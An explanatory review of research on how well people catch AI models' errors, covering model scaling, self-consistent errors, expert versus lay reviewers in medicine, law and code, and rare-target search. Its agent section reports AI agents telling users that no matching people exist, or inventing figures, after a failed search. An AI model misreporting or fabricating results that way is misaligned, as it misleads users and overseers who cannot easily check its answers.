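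Zhou and colleagues sorted answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, where "avoidant" covers refusals, evasions and text that isn't an answer. The larger and more heavily tuned models were correct more often, but they also avoided questions much less often and gave many more plausible wrong answers. Suppose an early model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, and a later one answers 60 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The later model is more useful, and users are right to prefer it, but its true error rate has risen from 20% to 35%. Evasions are also easy to notice, so when a model replaces them with wrong answers, its failures become harder to see.

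The people who checked answers often overlooked errors on difficult questions. Zhou and colleagues found that scaling and tuning had not produced a safe zone of easy questions, where either the models make no errors or people catch them all. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. Someone who has seen a model add two 50-digit numbers correctly has little reason to check its sum of 3,913 and 92, but the models sometimes got sums like that wrong.

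This design comes closer to varying ability than the main experiment by Wen and colleagues, because larger models within a family are generally more capable. But successive GPT models changed in several ways at once, including their training on human approval. Nine pairs of BLOOM and LLaMA models, with and without tuning, helped separate the effects of size and tuning, although the tuned LLaMA models were trained with RLHF and the tuned BLOOM models were trained on many tasks without human ratings.

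The results support the argument that people will miss more errors as they give models harder work. They are less clear on whether people miss a larger share of a better model's errors on the same work. A model's wrong answers can become more plausible even if readers still catch the same share of them.

Schellaert went further in a press release, AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, saying that "user supervision to correct errors is not the solution" because people rely on models too much. The newest model in the main study dates from 2023. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They call these examples anecdotal, and hand-picked cases cannot show how common the failures were. On SimpleQA, the fall in avoidance has also reversed in at least one later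 model, gpt-5-thinking-mini.

### Errors that a second try does not expose

Other researchers have studied the errors themselves, without human checkers. A student can test a chatbot's answer by asking again in a new conversation. If the chatbot first says the Suez Canal opened in 1867 and then says 1869, the student knows to look it up. But the wrong year seems more reliable if the chatbot says 1867 every time.

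In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions, then sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. They called an error a **self-consistent error** if all 15 answers had the same meaning as the original, and an inconsistent one otherwise. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

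Suppose a small model makes 600 inconsistent and 200 self-consistent errors on a test, and a large model makes 100 and 200. Asking each question enough times would expose the inconsistent errors, which are three-quarters of the small model's 800 errors but only a third of the large model's 300.

Automatic detectors had the same difficulty. Detectors are often scored by the chance that they rate a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, a method that measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning scored 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. A detector that read the model's internal states did better, but its score still fell from 0.92 for inconsistent errors to 0.79 for self-consistent ones.

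This is good evidence that the mix of errors changes with ability, because the models in each family differ mainly in size. But it applies only to checking an answer by repeating the question. Few users ask the same question 16 times, and a historian would catch the wrong year for the canal no matter how often the model repeated it.

Adding evidence from a second model raised the score from 0.79 to 0.87. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. The overlap may be greater among the few errors that strong models still make. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* tested recent models on multiple-choice questions. Their accuracy was close to the maximum, and different model families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions.

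### Outward signs of error

Users who don't know a subject might still spot a wrong answer if it looks different from a right one, for instance if it is vaguer or more hesitant. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) looked for such signs in August 2026 in the small model that Apple makes available to app developers, which runs on the user's device. They took 3,019 short answers that the model had given with high stated confidence, 2,161 of them wrong, and measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence.

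None of the 15 features differed enough between right and wrong answers to help tell them apart. A program that combined all the features scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8 out of 100, whether its answers were right or wrong.

The study had no human participants, and its 15 features, such as sentence length, don't include what the answer claims. A reader who knows that the canal opened in 1869 can recognize a wrong date without using any of those features. The result therefore applies best to users who know nothing about the subject and don't check the answer.

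It is also some evidence against the idea that errors become hard to notice only when a model becomes good. More than 70% of these confident answers were wrong, yet the wrong ones still looked like the right ones. Pandey and colleagues ran the same test on three other small models and say that Apple's errors were the hardest to detect. Their own figures contradict this. Errors from Google's Gemma were slightly harder to detect, with a score of 0.542 against 0.548 for Apple's model, while Llama and Ministral scored 0.591 and 0.641. Apple's model and Gemma also gave confident wrong answers most often, so the less reliable models made the errors that were harder to detect. This is the opposite of what the trend predicts, though four small models are too few to settle the matter.

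Pandey and colleagues asked Apple's model each question five times and withheld any answer that varied. On factual questions, this raised the share of correct answers among those given from 43% to 83%, but the model answered only 28% of the questions. The method works on errors that vary between attempts, so if Tan and colleagues are right about larger models, it would expose a smaller share of larger models' errors.

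### Severity and model size

Errors could also become more severe as they become rarer. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 questions to 21 open-weight models. AI judges scored each answer from 0 for correct to 4 for a confident fabrication, and three people rated a sample of 519 answers as a check. Wang then used *b*, a number from earthquake research that describes how quickly events become rarer as they get stronger. A low *b* means that the most severe errors make up a relatively large share of the serious ones.

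Models with the same error rate could have very different values of *b*. DeepSeek V3.2 and Ministral 14B both erred on 58.6% of questions, counting even slight imprecision as an error, but the frequency of DeepSeek's errors fell more slowly as severity increased. Among dense models, which use all their parameters for every word, larger ones tended to have a lower *b*, with a correlation of −0.56 on the AI judges' scores and −0.86 on the human ratings.

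These data do not show that better models make worse mistakes. The correlation depends on where the calculation starts. Wang's method chose a separate starting point for each model, usually high on the scale. With a fixed starting point of 1.5, which includes moderate errors, the correlation became +0.84. The larger models were not more accurate, either. Gemma 2 27B erred on 65.5% of the questions and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B on 49.6%. Among the dense models, those that erred more often tended to have a lower *b*, so the more accurate models tended to make milder errors on this test.

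An error's severity is separate from how hard it is to notice. Wang found that mild errors were mostly failures to recall a fact correctly, while fabrication was the most common cause of severe ones. A lawyer might catch an invented court ruling at once by searching for it, but never notice that a real ruling had the wrong year. Wang did not test which errors readers notice.

### Agents that report an empty search as a fact

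Some errors begin outside the model. AI agents often look things up through other companies' search services, which may return nothing because they failed to interpret the request. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a people-search service that returned 28,417 records for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", but reported success both times. An agent that receives the empty result has no direct way to tell that the service lists vice presidents under another term.

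Li and colleagues gave twelve models ordinary questions, such as how many people work in engineering at US companies, and let them use real commercial services. In 94 runs the agent ended with an empty result. In 41% of these it told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. Only 11 agents tried another search term, and none of them found the right one. Most answers contained some hedge, but 28% flatly denied that there was anyone to find.

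How noticeable the error was depended on what the agent did after its search failed. Almost anyone would reject the statement that US companies employ no engineers. But many users would have no reason to doubt an agent's answer that about 120,000 people work in human resources at US companies, and nothing in that answer showed that the search had failed. A single model produced eight of the invented figures, so a user's chance of noticing the error depended strongly on the model.

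The underlying mistake hardly varied between models. For one search field, the service's description gave only one example of an accepted term, and the models chose an unaccepted term in all 88 attempts, regardless of size, price or developer. After Li and colleagues added the full list of accepted terms to the tool's formal specification, none of 89 attempts failed. The researchers disclose that they work for or with the company whose platform they used to reach the services. An AI judge classified the agents' answers.

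If better models do not make fewer errors of this kind, these errors will make up a growing share of those that remain until someone fixes the tools. Some are even harder to notice than an empty result. Li and colleagues asked agents for certified pre-owned cars, which are used cars that the manufacturer or dealer has inspected. The car-sales service had a separate category for them, but its description mentioned only "used" and "new", and the agents searched for used cars in all 23 attempts. The search returned 21 plausible listings, so a user would have had to check whether each car was certified to discover that the agent had searched the wrong category.

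## Experiments comparing experts with lay people

Readers who know a subject should catch more errors in it, and researchers have measured the difference in science, medicine and programming. An early measurement used GPQA, a set of several hundred hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%.

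Rein and colleagues wanted questions that outsiders could not simply look up, so the gap between experts and lay people is wider than it would be for an easily found fact, such as the date of a canal. The participants also had to find the answer themselves, which can be harder than spotting a flaw in someone else's. But a person who does little better than chance after half an hour of searching has almost no basis for rejecting a chatbot's wrong choice. The experts also got about a third of the questions wrong, so one expert's verdict would be a poor reference answer for questions this hard.

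### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious the image looks. The first ten suggested categories were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

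A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with AI and once without. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms caused by harmless variations in the shape of an artery. The table gives the share of mammograms that readers put in the correct category, and the share of the false-alarm scans that they rated as normal.

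| Readers' experience | Mammograms, correct suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | Brain scans, no AI | Brain scans, AI false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups of mammogram readers scored within three points of each other, and experience seemed to make no difference. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. They had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to Inside Precision Medicine, but still got only 45.5% of those mammograms right. They may have noticed more than 45.5% of the errors, because a radiologist could reject the suggested category and then choose another wrong one.

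Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced radiologists rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two. Given those beliefs, it was sensible for them to follow the system. But it was right on only 38 of the 50 mammograms, and because it made no errors at the start, they had no early warning that it was unreliable.

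On the brain scans, false alarms did not change how often very experienced readers called a scan normal. That result is based on 30 readings per group and covers only false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. In both experiments, less experienced readers were easier to mislead.

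### Doctors given faulty advice from a chatbot

A chatbot gives reasons for its diagnosis, which a doctor can check against the facts of the case. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

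The physicians who received the planted errors put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. The trial does not report how many errors they caught. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the physicians with faulty suggestions were right on roughly 62% of the altered ones, or about 54% using the trial's adjusted difference of 18.3 points. Both figures may overstate how many errors they caught, since a physician could get a case right without ever opening the suggestion. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial cannot show how much the training helped.

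Medical students seem to do about as well. *Educational strategies for clinical supervision of artificial intelligence use* cites a study in which more than a third of advanced students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical scenarios.

Doctors can recognise natural errors early in their careers, at least when the model is weak and they can compare its answers with better ones from a specialist, which ordinary users rarely have. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) used 70 questions about medicines that hospital staff had sent to a drug information service. Three doctors, with one, four and 23 years of experience, compared the service's answers with those of ChatGPT 3.5 without knowing which was which. All three found factual errors more often in the chatbot's answers. The doctor with one year's experience gave the chatbot's answers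 a median quality score of 2 out of 5 and the service's answers a median of 5.

The people most easily misled by AI can also gain the most from it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions about rare blood diseases improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. The improvement was much smaller when the suggestions were biased.

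### Lay readers of medical advice

People without medical training caught far fewer natural errors in a study that *NEJM AI* published in 2025. In the preprint *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them as well. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. The researchers labelled 44% of the answers "low accuracy", meaning that most verdicts were "maybe" or worse. They then showed answers to 96 members of the public without saying who had written them.

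These readers rejected as invalid 13% of GPT-3's low-accuracy answers, 5% of its high-accuracy answers and 19% of the real doctors' answers. They were at least as suspicious of the doctors' answers as of GPT-3's low-accuracy ones. One patient had asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 replied that it might. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. A lay reader could not have learned from GPT-3's reply that the surgery treats a different problem.

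The 13% is only a rough detection rate, because a physician might say "maybe" to an answer that was incomplete but not wrong. The physicians may also have been too harsh. Shekar and colleagues had doctors rate GPT-3's answers alongside human ones. Those who knew the source rated GPT-3 as less accurate, while six others who did not know found no significant difference. So some of the answers that lay readers accepted may have been acceptable.

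Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found much higher detection with planted errors. They had an AI tool write 15 short chatbot conversations about five common complaints, and asked it to include inaccurate advice in five of the conversations. On average, 58% of the 115 participants disagreed that this advice was accurate, 23% agreed and the rest were neutral. While 77% rejected the bad advice on heartburn, only 42% rejected the bad advice on chest pain, where a mistake could be far more dangerous. Each complaint had only one inaccurate conversation, so the difference may come from the wording.

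The planted errors may have been more blatant than natural ones, because they came from a tool meant to give wrong answers, whereas GPT-3 was meant to give correct ones. Denecke and Gabarron also decided themselves which advice was accurate, and no clinician checked it.

Their participants also rejected accurate advice 14% of the time. Suppose a chatbot errs in 4% of its answers, and people judge every answer with the same rates of detection and false flags. They would flag about 15% of the answers, and only about one flag in seven would point to a real error. A company would learn little from those flags until an expert had sorted them.

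Pooling lay opinions can help catch some errors. For each of the five inaccurate conversations, more participants rejected the advice than accepted it, so a majority vote would have identified all five. A vote on GPT-3's low-accuracy answers would probably have approved most of them, since individual readers accepted 87%. When most people miss an error, asking more people makes the result more stable but doesn't correct it.

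### Wrong code and untested legal advice

Programmers can often test an answer by running it. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, collected answers from the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, to 517 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. Twelve programmers then compared 56 ChatGPT answers with answers by people. They could search the web and run code, and all of them tested part of at least one answer. They missed 39% of the wrong answers.

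Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between knowing the topic and catching the error, though half of the programmers blamed some of their misses on a lack of expertise. With 12 people and 56 answers, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Running the code may also have partly made up for missing knowledge. Programmers often missed errors when checking an answer meant working through long documentation or setting up the code to run.

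ChatGPT has changed a lot since 2023. Some errors in that study were ones "that human programmers barely make", such as a loop condition requiring a number to be both below 0 and above 10. If newer models no longer make such mistakes, the 61% may be too high for the errors that remain.

The best-known experiments on legal advice measured whether people trusted it, but not whether they noticed errors. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues showed advice on 18 legal problems, written by either lawyers or ChatGPT-4o, to people in the UK. Fifty people who did not know who had written the advice rated their confidence in acting on it at 7.2 out of 9 for ChatGPT and 6.7 for the lawyers. A second group of 78 had the same preference. Another 50 people, who knew the source, rated the two about equally.

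The researchers did not check whether the advice was correct, so ChatGPT's higher rating may have been deserved. In one of their examples, a homeowner wrote that the council had rejected a coloured metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT cited two Acts and advised complying. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that its colour and material matter only in special cases, such as conservation areas. If the lawyer was right, a homeowner who trusted ChatGPT might have replaced a legal fence and would have had no reason to complain about the advice.

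### Why experts catch more and still miss errors

Experts sometimes already know the answer, as a historian knows the date of the Suez Canal. They also know where errors are likely, which helps even when they don't know the answer. In another of the legal problems, the user's father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT used that name when it explained the offence. The lawyer first questioned the name and worked out that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984.

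Knowing when the law changed is just as useful for spotting errors. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on 60 problems in Indian contract law. The chatbots scored between 80% and 100% on each of the two sets of ten problems about how contracts are formed. On ten problems about court orders to carry out a contract, which a 2018 amendment had made easier to obtain, ChatGPT scored 70%, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. John and colleagues suspect that the chatbots relied on the many judgments from before the amendment. An Indian contract lawyer would know to check whether an answer reflected the amendment, while a client might not know the law had changed.

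Even so, experts miss errors when they lack time. The contractors who reviewed code for OpenAI had a median of five years' Python experience but still missed bugs, which the researchers blamed mainly on short reviews. Fabricated citations have passed expert review at scientific conferences, where a reviewer would have had to look up every reference to be sure of catching them.

Trust can have the same effect as a lack of time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy below its usual level.

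Expertise is also narrow, as the results of GPQA's skilled non-experts showed. A cardiologist who asks a chatbot about a skin rash knows more than most patients, but may not know which details a dermatologist would check.

### What readers go by instead

Readers who cannot judge the content of an answer often judge its form. Seven of the 12 programmers who had overlooked errors said ChatGPT's explanations had seemed logical, comprehensive and easy to read. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* took length, formality and citations as signs of quality, and had trouble separating correctness from qualities such as relevance and consistency. They relied more on appearances as the tasks became denser, when they most needed to check the content.

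Readers do not always prefer longer answers. The legal advice that participants preferred averaged 124 words, against 170 for the lawyers' advice, but it scored as harder to read on a standard readability index. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, though the study did not test this.

Denecke and Gabarron included both confident and tentative answers, but participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident either way, and the wording had little influence on how they judged it. Disclaimers made some participants more willing to seek a second opinion, but only in some conversations.

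Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference in length, emotional tone or readability between GPT-3's high-accuracy and low-accuracy medical answers. As in the tests of Apple's small model, these outward features were little help in telling them apart.

### Teaching people where a model fails

Users might catch more errors if they knew what a model is bad at. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tried to teach people this. Their program looked for groups of questions that an AI system often got wrong and described each group in words, so that users could learn when to ignore the system. The lessons helped people classifying images with AI assistance, but not people answering exam questions with GPT-3.5.

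Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why earlier attempts to teach people about LLMs' errors had not fully succeeded. They first looked for patterns worth teaching, which they defined as groups of questions where the model got at least a third wrong. They found such patterns, but the automatic methods for finding them gave mixed results, so the earlier participants may have learned poor descriptions.

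These lessons are usually scored by whether people answer more questions correctly, which also misses part of their benefit. In a user study, the lessons made people better at predicting when the model would fail, but people working with the model did not answer more questions correctly. Someone who has learned to distrust a chatbot's algebra must still be able to do the algebra to correct it. Distrust alone is useful for estimating errors, because a user can flag an answer without knowing the right one. But if a third of the answers in a group are wrong, a user who flags them all makes two false flags for every real error.

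Teaching users where a model fails may also prepare them for fewer of a better model's errors. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five skills on which GPT-3.5's failure rate met their threshold, and these accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one such skill, which accounted for 11.2%. This is partly because a more accurate model will have fewer skills above any fixed threshold. But a user who memorised all of these skills would still be prepared for a smaller share of GPT-4o's errors.

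Experience with AI errors may teach people to check AI answers, though the evidence for this is weak. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they verified the citations a chatbot gave them. Students who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated how often they checked at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. The researchers see checking as a reaction to being misled. Checking could also explain the encounters, because students who check citations are the ones who discover that some are fabricated.

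Warnings about individual answers look more promising than general lessons. The randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the suggestions contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on ratings from three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They did not have to remember the model's weaknesses to use the warnings, but such warnings can only help with errors that at least some of the rating models detect.

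### When most users are not experts

Chatbots answer questions on every subject, and nobody is an expert in more than a few. Suppose doctors ask a tenth of a chatbot's medical questions and catch 60% of the errors, while everyone else catches 13%, as in the GPT-3 study. Users would then catch about 18% of the errors overall, and the true error rate would be more than five times the noticed one. Even if the doctors caught every error, users would catch only about 22% overall.

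Doctors would also account for about a third of the noticed errors in this example, despite asking only a tenth of the questions. Developers who rely on noticed errors would learn disproportionately about doctors' questions, which may be quite different from patients' questions. An AI's answers could look unusually reliable in a subject with few expert users because hardly anyone can recognise the mistakes.

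These experiments show how a change in what people use AI for could widen the gap, although none compared people's detection of errors from an older and a newer model. A lawyer might catch 60% of a chatbot's errors in her own field and 13% in medicine. If she first asks only legal questions, then comes to trust the chatbot enough to make half of her questions medical, her detection rate falls to about 37%, assuming the chatbot errs equally often in both subjects. The actual number of errors rises from 1.7 to 2.7 times the number she notices, even if the chatbot's answers have not changed.

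## Experiments on checking work that is rarely wrong

People may also catch a smaller share of errors because errors have become rare, even if each one is as visible as before. Most of the evidence comes from studies of people searching pictures or supervising machines.

### Searching for rare objects

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for a target in cluttered pictures that somewhat resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Wolfe describes a similar experiment with guns and knives in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Volunteers missed about 20% of the weapons when there were 20 in 40 bags and about 40% when the same 20 were in 1,000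 bags.

Targets became 50 times rarer in the first experiment and 25 times rarer in the second, yet the correction factor rose by only about a third in each. The factor more than doubled in the earlier example of obvious and subtle errors. A change in the mix of errors could therefore affect it more than a change in how rare errors are.

People can also overlook a rare kind of target while finding common ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items were different objects from the common ones, so some may have been harder to recognise. Still, a chatbot user might watch for invented quotations but overlook a kind of error they have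 rarely seen.

### A higher threshold and a shorter search

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they demand before saying so. Suppose each answer leaves the reader with some degree of doubt. On a scale of doubt, correct answers average 0 and wrong answers average 2. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap. The reader flags every answer above a threshold. If a missed error is as bad as a false flag, the threshold that produces the fewest wrong verdicts is:

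threshold = 1 + ½ ln((1 − *e*) / *e*)

Here *e* is the true error rate and ln is the natural logarithm. The threshold rises as errors become rarer, because a dubious-looking answer is then more likely to be correct. The table applies the formula to 1,000 answers from each of two models, with true error rates of 14% and 4%.

| | Old model, best threshold | New model, old threshold | New model, best threshold |
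|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.91 | 1.91 | 2.59 |
| Errors caught | 75 of 140 | 21 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| False flags | 24 | 27 | 5 |
| Detection rate | 54% | 54% | 28% |

Raising the threshold reduces the reader's wrong verdicts on the new model's answers from 46 to 34, but the reader also catches about half as many errors. The correction factor rises from 1.9 to 3.6, although the errors look the same as before. If missing an error is worse than raising a false flag, both thresholds should be lower, but the new model's threshold is still higher than the old one's by the same amount.

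In this model, rarity reduces detection most when errors are subtle. If wrong answers averaged 4 on the scale instead of 2, the detection rate would fall only from 94% to 89% as errors became rarer.

People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which people searching for rarer targets looked at fewer objects and said "absent" more quickly. Correct finds and false alarms both became less frequent, as we would expect if people had a higher threshold for reporting a target. But someone who never looks at the target will miss it whatever their threshold, just as a student who stops reading after the second paragraph cannot catch a wrong date in the fourth.

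People checking for rare errors may also let their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Mind wandering would be a lapse, whereas raising the threshold can be a sensible response to rare errors.

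### The dispute over hasty answers

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the target but had already pressed the key for "absent". They had 20 young adults search for a tool, such as a hammer, among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Each person judged 1,400 displays, averaging less than three seconds per display. Half of the participants could press another key to reverse their previous answer.

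| Displays containing a tool | 50% | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools missed, no correction allowed | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Tools missed by the other group, before corrections | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Tools missed by the other group, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

Once corrections were counted, rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect. Nearly all the corrections reversed misses, so people had often noticed the tool a moment too late. But the corrected miss rate still rose from 4% to 10% when tools were rare, and with only ten people in each group, the experiment could have failed to detect a smaller effect.

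Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty key presses explained misses in radiology, where readers typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. They also cited a 2003 laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues, which found that the frequency of disease did not significantly affect radiologists' accuracy.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists during their normal work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the screening service of an urban hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed were found by all six.

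The setting changed along with the frequency of cancer. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that their verdicts would not affect a patient. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, but people may also look harder when they know they are being tested. The false positive rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. If the only change had been a higher threshold for calling a mammogram abnormal, signal detection theory would predict a clinic rate of about 10%. The gap between 10% and 20% is only five mammograms and may be chance, but it could also mean that the radiologists searched less thoroughly in the clinic.

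The null result from 2003 is consistent with this. Gur's team had measured how well radiologists separated diseased from healthy cases across all possible thresholds for calling a case diseased, and that measure can stay the same while the threshold a radiologist uses moves. In 2008 the team reanalysed the data and found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with how common disease was.

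Trained airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, and drivers miss more road hazards when hazards are rare, according to research cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Most attempted remedies have had little success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including pairing searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets, but they also increased false alarms.

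Slower responses did not help, which suggests that haste is not the whole explanation. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that the penalties for fast responses gave people a second task, watching their own speed. That could explain why the two laboratory results differ, but it does not explain the misses in the mammography study.

### Supervising reliable machines

People who supervise machines may stop checking them for similar reasons. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on automation bias and on **complacency**, which means monitoring an automatic system too little. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Both experts and novices are prone to it, and practice alone does not eliminate it. A student writing an essay to a deadline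 is in a similar position, because checking dates takes time away from writing.

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared more and less automated systems. While the automation worked, people generally did better with more of it (average rank correlation 0.51). When it failed and they had to do the task by hand, those who had used more automation did worse (correlation −0.34 across nine experiments).

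The trade-off was sharper in six experiments comparing systems that only analysed information with systems that also chose what to do. The correlations were 0.68 and −0.90 in these experiments, although not all six measured performance after a breakdown. By analogy, a person might catch a chatbot's mistake more easily if the chatbot only laid out the relevant law than if it also decided whether to appeal.

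This research is only indirect evidence about rare errors, because the experiments varied how much work the machine did rather than how often it failed. They also measured how well people took over after a breakdown, which is a different skill from noticing a plausible wrong answer while the system appears to be working.

### Varying how often an AI is wrong

Few experiments have varied how often an AI is wrong and counted the errors that people catch. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports the five closest. Online participants judged whether each of 120 cloudy images contained a perfect T among shapes resembling an L. In four of the experiments, a simulated AI drew a box around any T it had supposedly found. It sometimes boxed an L in an image without a T or left a T unmarked. The researchers told participants that the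 AI might be wrong but gave them no feedback.

The second experiment varied the AI's accuracy from 50% to 95% of the images. Participants' overall accuracy rose with the AI's, from 87% to 97%. But they accepted a significantly larger share of the false boxes from the 95% version than from the 50% version, even though checking a box only meant looking at a single letter. That comparison is rough, because each participant saw only two images with false boxes from the most accurate AI.

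The later experiments gave mixed results. The table shows how often participants answered correctly when the AI was wrong.

| Experiment and type of AI error | AI 70% accurate | AI 80% accurate | AI 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, false boxes | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| Second, unmarked Ts | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| Third, false boxes only | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| Third, unmarked Ts only | 48% | 43% | 37% |
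| Third, false boxes when they were two-thirds of errors | 58% | 73% | 89% |
| Fifth, false boxes after a general warning | 49% | 64% | 63% |
| Fifth, unmarked Ts after a general warning | 35% | 35% | 41% |

When the AI made only one kind of error, people detected fewer of the errors as they became rarer, but the decline was not statistically significant. When two-thirds of its errors were false boxes, people caught significantly more of those from the more accurate AI. Matzen and colleagues suggest that the later participants may explain the difference, because they were not required to have the recruitment site's qualification for consistently good work. These participants accepted many errors at every level of accuracy, so their checking had little room to decline as the AI improved. The experiments weakly support the claim that people detect errors less often when errors are rarer.

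Participants also estimated how accurate the AI had been. In the second experiment, 98 guessed too low and 42 too high, so people who miss errors do not necessarily overestimate the AI's accuracy. Among those who used the 50% version, people who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the images it got wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated correctly. Matzen and colleagues infer that the people who overestimated relied too heavily on the boxes. Missing errors could also have caused the overestimates, since people who overlook errors will tend to think there were fewer of them.

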